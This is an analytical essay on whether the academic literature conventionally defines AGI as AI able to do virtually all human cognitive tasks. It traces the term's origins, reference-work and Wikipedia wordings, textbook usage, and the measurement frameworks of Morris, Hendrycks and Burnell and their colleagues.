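# Is AGI conventionally defined in the academic literature as the ability to do virtually all human cognitive tasks?

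## The claim, and where the term AGI came from

Reference works on artificial intelligence commonly report that artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can. Cognitive tasks require thinking, such as reasoning, remembering or understanding language, rather than physical ability. The claim is about how scholars use the term, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has built such a machine or ever will.

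The usage matters because people have begun to say that AGI exists. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, had said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. If scholars share one fixed meaning, that omission is fairly harmless, because listeners can supply the meaning themselves and check Huang's claim against the evidence. Without a shared meaning, two people could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The journalist George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by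 others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, meaning programs that do one kind of thing, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, gives a practical sign of narrowness in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023): if the context or the task changes a little, people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works well again. Superintelligence is AI that is far more intelligent than humans. Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence can't be placed on a single scale because they involve both generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance, which is how well it does each one. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which has superhuman performance but little generality.

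Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. At least one article in a scholarly setting, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* from Marine Corps University, treats the two terms as synonyms and defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. This definition is much more demanding than the one in the reference works.

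A definition also differs from an operationalization, which makes a definition measurable by specifying tasks, a scoring rule and a pass mark. One example is the "coffee test", in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. People often credit the test to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Researchers can agree on a definition and still disagree about how to test for it. A definition is conventional when members of a community use the word that way and expect each other to. Proposing a good definition isn't enough to make it conventional, and a community can settle on a poor one. The AGI Society reports that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, but there could still be a conventional definition.

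### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories, or a military production system run by AI without people, would tempt evenly matched rivals to strike first. He defined the AI he had in mind by three conditions. The systems had to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, be able to acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle.

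The people who made the term popular did not know of this paper. In 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book by researchers who wanted to build machines with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since narrow AI is also real. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* he recalls emailing friends for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers 2002 or so. Peter Voss, who wrote a chapter of the book, told an Intel interviewer that he, Goertzel and Legg decided on the title together. His account may not conflict with Goertzel's, since Goertzel also says that several contributors discussed the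 choice. Citations give different dates for the book because Springer issued the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007.

The editors who launched the term AGI turned down "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel disliked the implication that existing programs were weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a thesis of John Searle's about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had a welcome echo of the g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The editors also turned down "Human-Level Intelligence", which was appearing in the titles of academic workshops. In their preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) object that human minds vary and are good at some tasks and bad at others, so it is very hard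 to say what the human level would be for a machine that does not work like a human. Their choice bears on the claim that AGI conventionally means matching humans, because they passed over the name that would have made that comparison explicit.

A research community then formed around the title. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, showed him how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008, along with a journal. He wanted the conferences to be neutral about how to build AGI and equally open to logicians, brain modellers and mathematicians. Although this neutrality applied to methods, a young field trying to attract everyone also had little reason to insist on one definition. In 2023, Goertzel still wrote that no precise definition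 was broadly accepted.

### How the two early definitions differ

Goertzel and Pennachin warn that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". They then define an AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created.

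The most obvious difference between the two definitions is that Gubrud measures the machine against humans, while the book's definition does not mention them. Gubrud refers to humans twice, once for the power of the brain and once for the work that the machine takes over. The definitions also differ in how wide a range of uses or abilities they require. Gubrud's "essentially any phase" is close to a universal claim, though only within industry and war. The book's "a variety" sets no particular number, so a fairly modest system could meet it.

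Both texts include learning, but only the book's definition makes it a test in its own right. Gubrud's system has to acquire general knowledge, but the final criterion is whether it can replace human brains in given jobs. Under the book's definition, a system has to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. A system that started with every skill but could learn nothing further would fail that definition, however useful it was.

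The definitions also differ on whether AGI needs something like an inner life. Goertzel and Pennachin require some self-understanding. Gubrud requires none, and writes that the systems need not be conscious or have any other competence "that is not strictly relevant to their application". A machine that could run every mine and plan every battle, but could not follow a joke or comfort a friend, might well satisfy Gubrud's definition without being able to do virtually every cognitive task a human can do, as the reference works' definition requires.

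Later quotations of Gubrud do not always show this. Burnell and colleagues leave out the words "industrial or military", so the systems become usable in essentially any phase of "operations", which reads much more like a statement about human abilities in general. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) quote the sentence in full in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They class it among analogies to the human brain, because rivalling the brain in complexity is a condition on a system's internal workings as well as its abilities. That seems right but incomplete, since Gubrud adds that the systems do not have to be modelled on the brain, and so he seems to be comparing scale rather than design.

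Neither text gives a breadth definition of AGI, meaning one that requires matching humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Gubrud's definition is closer to one based on work, and the book's is closer to one based on learning. This is only weak evidence against the reference works, because the meanings of words often change and the claim is about what scholars mean now. But if the breadth definition is the convention, scholars adopted it later, so the evidence for it has to come from later writing.

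### What exactly the claim says

Whether the claim is true could depend on how any one of several terms in it is defined, including "academic literature." Journal articles and conference proceedings clearly belong, but Gubrud's paper was a conference poster, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* came entirely from researchers at Google DeepMind, a company laboratory. Excluding company researchers would remove some of the most detailed work on defining AGI, while including everything companies publish would let in mission statements and advertising. A sensible boundary includes research writing that engages with other research, whoever employs the author. It also includes fields beyond computer science, and a philosopher, an economist and a military analyst may not mean the same thing by AGI.

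A system that could do 60 percent of human cognitive tasks would satisfy a definition that said "most" but fall well short of one that said "virtually all". Definitions that say "most", "a wide range" or "a variety" therefore don't quite support the claim, although a generous reader might treat them as looser wordings of the same idea. Whether we read them strictly or generously makes a real difference to the result.

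The word "cognitive" excludes tasks that need a body, but some descriptions of generally intelligent machines include them. According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to grease a car and have a fight, as well as read Shakespeare and tell jokes. The coffee test also involves physical tasks. Even work explicitly about cognition sometimes includes physical abilities. One of the ten cognitive faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, the production of outputs, includes motor movements.

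"Can do" is ambiguous in two ways. First, it could refer to what a system can do today or to what it could learn to do. Suppose a system knows nothing of bookkeeping but would master it in a week from a textbook. On a strict reading it cannot do the task, but it has the quality that Goertzel and Pennachin cared about. Second, the phrase doesn't specify how well the system has to do the task, or compared with whom. "A human" could mean an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive, and these are very different standards.

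### How strong a convention

"Conventionally" can mean at least three things. The weakest is leading usage, in which the breadth definition is the most frequent, though perhaps not common in absolute terms. In majority usage, more than half of all uses follow it. In settled usage, scholars assume it unless an author says otherwise. Suppose that of 100 papers, 40 defined AGI by breadth, 35 by learning and 25 by paid work. Breadth would lead without having a majority. With 60 papers it would have a majority, but the usage would still not be settled if the other 40 used different definitions without comment and nobody found that odd.

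Showing that one definition leads in the literature would require a sample of definitions and a rule for sorting them, and the rule matters as much as the sample. Definitions based on breadth may lead easily if "most tasks", "virtually all tasks" and "all tasks" are grouped together, but there may be no leading definition if they are counted separately.

How most authors use the term is harder to show, because many use it without defining it. Published collections of definitions are the nearest thing to a count, but they can only include authors who wrote a definition down. Those authors may be unusual, since people often define a word because they are unhappy with how others use it. A collection could therefore make a field look more divided than it is.

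The best evidence that a term has a settled meaning is how authors use it when they are not discussing definitions. Mathematicians do not stop to define "prime number", and one who wanted to count 1 as a prime would have to warn the reader. If AGI were as settled, authors who meant the ability to do virtually all human cognitive tasks would mostly leave the term unexplained, and authors who meant something else would say so. But a missing definition alone is weak evidence. Authors may leave AGI undefined because everyone agrees on its meaning, or because they have not noticed that they disagree. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this second possibility an illusion of consensus in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether readers who disagree about AGI disagree about machines or about what the term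 means.

In the reference works, "usually" implies that most uses of AGI share one meaning, and "conventionally" suggests that a reader may take that meaning for granted. If the breadth definition were only the most common of several, the claim would be overstated, though it would have some basis.

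## The case that a convention exists

The best single piece of evidence for the claim is in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which a large international panel of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the capabilities and risks of AI for policymakers. The report defines AGI as a hypothetical system that does at least as well as humans "on all or almost all cognitive tasks". A separate entry describes cognitive tasks as activities that involve processing information, solving problems, making decisions and thinking creatively, "as distinct from physical tasks", and gives analysing data, writing and programming as examples. This nearly matches the definition in the reference works, and it comes from people who do or study AI research.

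The AGI entry has no caveat, which is more telling because the panel adds caveats elsewhere. Under "open source model", it notes that people still disagree about which components a developer must release. It describes "frontier AI" as a term people sometimes use, then defines it for the purposes of the report. The panel also uses a separate term, "general-purpose AI", for systems that can perform "a variety of tasks", so it evidently did not think variety was enough for AGI, although Goertzel and Pennachin used the phrase "a variety" in 2007.

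Unlike a glossary entry, which is an example of usage, some works make claims about how other people use the term, and those claims could be wrong. *AGI*, a short 2025 briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, says that AGI "is commonly defined" as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks", "though definitions vary across sources". It cites no source for the claim that this definition is common. The rest of the briefing instead uses AGI to mean AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

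METR's warning that it is departing from the common meaning of AGI could be evidence of a convention, but it fits the opposite view too, since careful authors also announce their definitions when a word has no settled meaning. METR seems to think its own meaning is still close to the common one, because it goes on to describe AGI as able to automate "cognitive tasks across domains", from legal analysis to drug discovery.

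AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers explain AI risk to newcomers, makes a slightly stronger claim. According to its article *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, AGI is "most commonly defined" as AI that performs at least about as well as people on "essentially all" of their cognitive tasks. A footnote adds that there is no universally agreed definition and that several terms exist for similar concepts. The two statements are compatible because a definition can be the most common one even if many people reject it.

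IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, goes further in its unsigned topic page *Artificial general intelligence*, claiming that "most working definitions" require a machine to be as broadly capable as humans in cognitive tasks. IEEE then lists three matters that researchers actively dispute: whether generality requires a body, whether a machine has to learn from as few examples as a human does, and whether the ability to replace workers is the right criterion. However, the page opens by describing AGI in terms of competence that transfers across arbitrary tasks, and includes efficient learning of new skills among the things that distinguish AGI. Either its author preferred a learning definition to the usual one, or the author saw both as describing the same thing.

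DeepLearning.AI, an education company, gives the strictest wording. Its *AGI Defined* states that AGI is "commonly defined" as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, so a system that failed at one such task would not qualify. This sentence appears in a summary of *Levels of AGI*, in which Morris and colleagues describe less agreement. They guess that 100 AI experts would probably give "100 related but different definitions", a line that the blog Zbigatron (2023) calls the key to their introduction. Readers who stress "related" can cite the line as evidence of a convention, and those who stress "different" can cite it as evidence against one.

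Other reference works support the claim less directly. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports "no consensus among experts" about what exactly should qualify. This may not rule out a convention, because experts could agree roughly but disagree about the exact requirements. An EBSCO library reference entry defines AGI as AI that can meet or exceed human intellect, and Scientific American calls it, at its simplest, shorthand for a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence. Neither definition mentions tasks. They amount to the breadth definition only if having human intelligence means being able to do what humans do, which is not obvious. A bright ten-year-old has human intelligence but could not do most of the cognitive tasks that adults do.

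### Wikipedia's first sentence

Many people probably first meet a definition of AGI on Wikipedia, where editors have changed the required range of tasks at least twice since 2024. In May 2024, the article described AGI as AI that performs as well as or better than humans "on a wide range of cognitive tasks". In March 2026, it described AGI as matching or surpassing human capabilities "across virtually all cognitive tasks". By late November 2026, editors had changed "virtually all" to "most or all".

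The last change makes the definition considerably easier to meet, though it looks small. Anything that can do all cognitive tasks can also do most of them, so "most or all" is logically the same as "most". A system could have failed the March definition and passed the November one without improving.

The November sentence's only footnote cites a November 2023 news article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review, "Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence". An article about a company proposing a definition is odd evidence that the term already had one. The proposal, *Levels of AGI*, requires a "competent" AGI to outperform half of skilled adults in a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is closer to Wikipedia's 2024 wording than to either later version, so the footnote gives little support to "most or all" and would have given even less to "virtually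 all".

This history still offers some support for a convention. All three versions compare machines with humans across cognitive tasks, and the editors changed only how many tasks the machine must be able to do. None of the versions defines AGI by learning or by paid work in its first sentence. Learning comes up a sentence or two after the definition in the March and November versions, where an AGI system can carry skills from one domain to another and solve novel problems.

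In November the first sentence also called AGI "hypothetical", as METR and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* do. If that were part of the definition, no existing machine could be AGI, whatever it could do. The word presumably described the state of technology at the time of writing. But a reader who looked up AGI to check Huang's announcement in September could have mistaken it for part of the definition.

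### The textbook by Russell and Norvig

Textbooks are a good place to look for settled meanings because students learn a field's vocabulary from them. In the fourth edition (2020) of the standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the passage that introduces AGI does not define it as the ability to do any intellectual task that a human can do. Secondary sources nevertheless credit the book with that definition.

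Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig explain there that several founders of AI research, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, grew unhappy with the field's focus on specific applications. They wanted it to return to its broader goals, and called this effort human-level AI. According to Russell and Norvig, the idea was that a machine "should be able to learn to do anything a human can do". They then mention the AGI movement as "another effort with similar goals". Here they use AGI as the name of a group of researchers and their project, and give no test that a machine could pass or fail.

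The description of human-level AI does not match the breadth definition, though someone might reasonably apply it to AGI because the goals are similar. "Learn to do" describes what a machine could acquire, so a system with few skills could qualify if it learned well enough. "Anything" is also not limited to cognitive tasks, and would seem to include physical ones such as plumbing and ballet.

In the opening chapter of the third edition (2010), Russell and Norvig do call the whole field of AI "relevant to any intellectual task". Someone may have remembered the phrase and attached it to AGI. This is a guess, but it would explain how the definition came to be credited to such a respected source.

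Critics quote the same textbook for a very different idea, that AGI "looks for a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". The quotation is accurate for the third edition, where Russell and Norvig trace the idea to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. This description doesn't compare AGI with humans, and an algorithm that learned slowly in every possible environment might satisfy it but be very bad at human tasks. The fourth edition's passage on AGI omits that sentence. Russell and Norvig also moved the topic from the history of AI to a discussion of AI's risks and benefits, where they ask whether we will create intelligence comparable to or greater than our own.

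These revisions give the convention some modest support. Between 2010 and 2020, the field's standard textbook brought its account of AGI closer to human-level AI and dropped a description that had nothing to do with humans. The changes may only have been meant to shorten the passage. The textbook also lists AGI as a key term without defining it on its own, which we would not expect if the field had one definition that every student ought to know.

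### Whether the definitions share a core

The wordings differ a lot, so the best argument for a convention is that the differences rarely matter. Given an agreed list of 1,000 human cognitive tasks, a system that could do 300 would fail every definition that requires at least "most" tasks. A system that could do 995 would meet all of those definitions except DeepLearning.AI's, which requires every task. The definitions give different results only for systems in between, and until recently no such systems existed.

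Many ordinary words have a conventional meaning even though people disagree about borderline cases. People disagree about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, but they agree about men of 150 and 210 centimetres, so nobody concludes that "tall" has no conventional meaning. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress toward AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. This comparison fits AGI better than height does, because it involves getting closer to something. People may draw the edge of the region in different places, but the exact edge matters only near the end of the drive. A driver who has just left Los Angeles knows which way to go and knows that she has not arrived.

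If AGI is a vague term of this kind, arguments about the word could have become more heated as AI improved without the word changing or losing its meaning. In 2010, every AI system was so far from the border that its exact location didn't matter, but by 2026 some systems were close enough that it did. We should expect people to disagree about borderline cases of a vague term, even one with a conventional meaning.

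However, the comparison assumes that everyone is going to the same place. A driver from Los Angeles to Sacramento uses the same motorway as a driver to San Francisco for most of the journey. In the first few hours, the two could agree that they were heading north and had a long way to go, and easily fail to notice that they had different destinations. In the same way, a chess program from the 1990s is not AGI whether we define the term by breadth, by learning or by paid work. Scholars would agree about such cases if they shared one vague meaning, but they would also agree if they had several meanings that excluded the same primitive systems.

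The natural reply is that the breadth definition is the most inclusive description of a shared goal, and that the rival definitions describe parts of it that particular authors care about. Learning is itself a cognitive task, so a machine that could do virtually all human cognitive tasks could pick up a new card game or a foreign language, and it would satisfy most definitions based on learning. Office work also consists largely of cognitive tasks, so the machine could presumably do the non-physical work in METR's definition, provided that it performed at an expert level. This overlap would explain why IEEE opens with the acquisition of skills and then reports breadth as the majority view, apparently without seeing a conflict.

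I think this reply is half right, because a definition has to tell us both which systems qualify and which do not. Nearly everyone would probably accept that a system able to do virtually all human cognitive tasks is AGI, except people who require a body, some form of self-understanding or abilities far beyond the human level. But it does not follow that a system must be able to do virtually all of these tasks to qualify. Software that did the vast majority of non-physical paid work at an expert level would be AGI under METR's definition even if it were useless at unpaid tasks, such as keeping track of a family quarrel. Someone who defines AGI by the ability to learn could apply the term to a system that had so far learned very little.

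The same problem arises among breadth definitions. They have in common only what the least demanding one requires, which is ability at "most" cognitive tasks, or at "a wide range" if we include Wikipedia's wording from 2024. This supports the statement that AGI means roughly human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. It does not single out "virtually all", except as a level high enough that few people would still object.

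### How far reference works can be trusted

Many works can repeat a definition even if few people have checked how scholars use the word. *What is AGI?*, a page of personal notes, describes AI that would match or surpass human capabilities "across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is almost exactly Wikipedia's sentence from March 2026, so counting both as evidence of usage would very likely count the same evidence twice.

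The more serious works are not fully independent either. METR's briefing cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report several times, and IEEE refers its readers to the report for evidence on AI capabilities and risks. Neither cites it for the definition of AGI, so this doesn't prove copying, but the wordings are similar enough to make a common origin plausible. METR's briefing, the panel's glossary and Wikipedia all describe AGI as equalling or exceeding humans across some large share of "cognitive tasks", and they differ only in the size of that share.

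Most of these works are also introductions for newcomers. Someone writing an introduction needs one definition to get started, and has a reason to call it the common one even when specialists are divided. Published collections of definitions may have the opposite bias and overrepresent authors who dislike the usual meaning. None of the works that call the breadth definition common or most common gives a count or cites a survey of the literature. They may well be right, since people who read a great deal about AI develop a sense of how others use the term. But it is hard to tell from such an impression whether most authors use the definition or whether it is only more common than any other.

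Copying can also help establish a definition. Repeating a false news report doesn't make it true, but when enough people repeat a definition and expect each other to understand it, the word comes to have that meaning. Researchers read encyclopedias and glossaries too, especially when they write about a subject at the edge of their own field. An economist or a lawyer who needs a definition of AGI for a paper may well take one from there. Reference works could therefore create a convention that did not exist when they first reported it.

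This supports the claim about academic literature only if scholars are among the people who repeat the definition, so the panel's glossary is stronger evidence than the other sources. The panel was using the term itself, in a long technical review with hundreds of references, and "all or almost all" had to be acceptable to a group with varied backgrounds and opinions. If many of its members had thought the wording plainly wrong, we might expect a note of disagreement like the one under "open source model".

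This evidence has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is about general-purpose AI, and little in it depends on where AGI begins, so a member who disliked the entry had little reason to contest it. An expert on biological weapons may never have thought about it. The panel also wanted to give policymakers in different countries a shared understanding, which is a good reason to choose one clear definition even if researchers use several. But people often follow a convention without much thought and accept wording they would not have chosen, so the panel's acceptance of the breadth definition is some evidence of a convention even if only a few members ever discussed it.

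## Which tasks, which people, what score: how breadth definitions differ

Nobody could apply the expert panel's phrase "all or almost all cognitive tasks" to a real machine without making four further choices. The tester has to pick a set of tasks (T), a reference group of people to compare the machine with (R), a level within that group that the machine must reach on each task (L), and the share of tasks on which it must reach that level (S). Breadth definitions then all have the same form. A system is AGI if:

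(number of tasks in T on which the system reaches level L of group R) ÷ (number of tasks in T) ≥ S

"Most", "virtually all" and "all" are different values of S. One-sentence definitions usually give S and leave the rest vague. This makes them hard to compare, because a definition with a weaker word for S can be harder to meet. Suppose T contains 100 tasks, and a system beats the median adult on 96 of them but the median skilled adult on only 40. The system is AGI if the definition requires "virtually all tasks, compared with average adults", but not if it requires "most tasks, compared with skilled adults". Wikipedia's change from "virtually all" to "most or all" made its definition easier to meet only because the editors didn't change the other parts.

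Even counting the tasks is difficult. "Practising law" could be one task or several hundred, and splitting it up gives law more weight in the total. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that "human-level intelligence" can't be the basis of a theoretical definition, because it has no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed limit on time or computing power. That seems right about mathematical definitions, but conventional meanings rarely need to be so fully specified. Doctors and patients use the word "healthy" successfully without an agreed way of combining the condition of each organ into an overall score.

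*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that "better than the average human" also leaves the conditions of the comparison unstated. A person with a week and a library will do better than the same person with an hour and a pencil. The formula can include such conditions in the description of each task, but someone has to specify them. Three groups of researchers have tried to supply at least some of these missing details, in different ways.

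### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate generality and performance separately. They class a system as narrow if it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels, starting with level 0 for non-AI tools such as calculators. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

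Each system then gets a label that combines the two ratings. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is Virtuoso Narrow AI. In September 2023, the team rated ChatGPT and similar chatbots as Emerging AGI, because they matched skilled adults at short essays and simple programming but not at most tasks. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still put AI at this level.

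The team thought that Competent AGI, the level above Emerging AGI, was probably the best match for many existing definitions. They did not think any public system had reached it, although the label "Emerging AGI" could suggest that AGI had arrived by 2023. Their view of the best match is among the more useful evidence about usage in the paper, because it is a judgement by specialists about what other people mean. In the formula, Competent AGI sets R to skilled adults, L to the median and S to "most". The paper's opening paragraph likewise describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human "at most tasks". Both statements support the idea of a shared breadth definition, though a weaker one than "virtually all".

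The value of S changes elsewhere in the paper. Morris and colleagues write that testers could treat a system as general, for practical purposes, if it passed the majority of a future AGI benchmark. They then say they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100, because individual people are also uneven and we still call them generally intelligent. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI. Taken literally, that would make S equal to 100 percent. They acknowledge that the right share is an open research question. Since the same researchers move between "most" and "nearly all" within a few paragraphs, other authors probably don't choose between these words very carefully either, and it may be a mistake to read much into the difference.

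They leave T open as well. They don't supply a benchmark, since nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do, but they suggest building one that testers would keep adding to. They also ask whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Compulsory tasks would complicate the formula, because a system could reach the required share of tasks and still fail.

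Choosing skilled adults for R has a large effect. Most adults cannot read Hungarian, so a very poor translation program would beat the median adult at translating it. Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing a system only with people who have the relevant skill. Todd's practical reason for doing so is that employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random. But the median skilled adult is a different person for each task. No one translates Hungarian, audits accounts and diagnoses skin diseases as well as the median person trained in each, so no human being would qualify as Competent AGI.

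Definitions of superintelligence, the top of the scale, have the same ambiguity between one person and many. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every individual human at a wide range of tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as more capable than large organizations of humans, which is presumably much harder to achieve. Both papers come from Google DeepMind and share an author, Shane Legg.

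Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five levels of generality instead of two. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and they grade it by how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This amounts to reporting the share of tasks a system masters instead of only whether that share exceeds S. A graded scale is more informative, but anyone who wants to know whether a system is AGI still has to pick a level.

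### A score based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that thinks at least as well as "a well-educated adult", and across as wide a range of mental abilities. The definition explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults, so this AGI would be comparable to one person rather than to a whole workforce, the comparison that fits Competent AGI.

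They choose their tasks using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which describes how human mental abilities are related. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose thousands of people take 50 tests. Those who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at keeping track of several shapes at once, so psychologists infer that a common ability, working memory, contributes to both. A century of such studies has produced a hierarchy with three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as working memory, about 16 of them according to *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025). The top layer is the g factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well in one broad ability to do well in the others.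 Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from CHC, weight each at 10 percent, and divide each into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (working out a rule from examples), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. The tests of long-term memory storage include asking a system what was on yesterday's grocery list. Testers can grade the answers by hand and use whatever questions are best at the time, so two careful testers could reach somewhat different totals.

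The team scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain is out of 10.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
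| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both totals are for models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the project page listed no newer totals in August 2026. The results still illustrate a jagged profile well, in which a system is far above human level in some areas and below it in others. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

The pass mark is stricter than the definition. To count as AGI, a system has to score 100 percent, solving every task in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would lose marks in calculus, or in judging whether a musical note is out of place. A machine that only matched a typical well-educated adult would therefore satisfy the team's one-sentence definition but fail their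 test.

### A profile instead of a total

In a March 2026 paper on measuring progress toward AGI, Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten parts, but their list is quite different. It has eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine the others (problem solving and social cognition). Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing habits.

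Mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge make up 30 percent of the Hendrycks score, but Burnell and colleagues treat them as smaller parts of other faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a full domain, whereas Burnell and colleagues report it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Planning is worth one point out of 100 in the Hendrycks framework and is a main component of a faculty in the Burnell framework. Both teams drew on decades of research into human cognition and still chose differently, so that research evidently does not determine the contents of T.

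Burnell and colleagues propose three steps. Testers would give the system a wide range of tasks that it had not seen in training. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who had completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high school diploma. Finally, they would work out what percentage of the sample the system beat in each of ten faculties, to produce a profile of the system. The paper gives hypothetical profiles, but no scores for real systems.

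They never say which profile would amount to AGI. One of their hypothetical systems falls below the human median in at least one faculty, so they conclude it would probably struggle in some real situations. Another is above the median in all ten and would probably do well in many. A third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so it could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would still want further checks. They write that a system that lagged behind humans in any one faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence. So S is all ten faculties, while L remains open.

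Requiring above-median ability in all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet it (1/2 to the tenth power, or 1/1,024). Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but probably still a minority of the sample. The standard therefore excludes many people whom most people would consider generally intelligent.

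The formula makes the differences easier to see:

| Framework | Tasks (T) | Reference group (R) | Level (L) | Share (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Wide range, no fixed list | Adults with the relevant skill | Median | "Most", or a very high percentage |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests in ten CHC domains | Well-educated adult | Full marks | All |
| Burnell and colleagues | Tests of ten faculties | Adults with upper secondary education | Not fixed | All ten faculties |

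People who announce AGI can easily mix these definitions. Aguilera Briones examines the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim takes its reference group from Hendrycks and colleagues, but they require full marks everywhere, which is much stricter than "many". Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim held under a performance-based definition but failed under the psychological one.

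### Whether physical skills count

Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills for AGI, though they think such skills make a system more general. They allow that a system might need experience of the physical world to learn some cognitive tasks, in which case a body would be a means of reaching AGI rather than part of its definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". But their speed domain includes reaction times and a test of how quickly a system can draw circles with a mouse pointer, which in humans depends partly on hand control.

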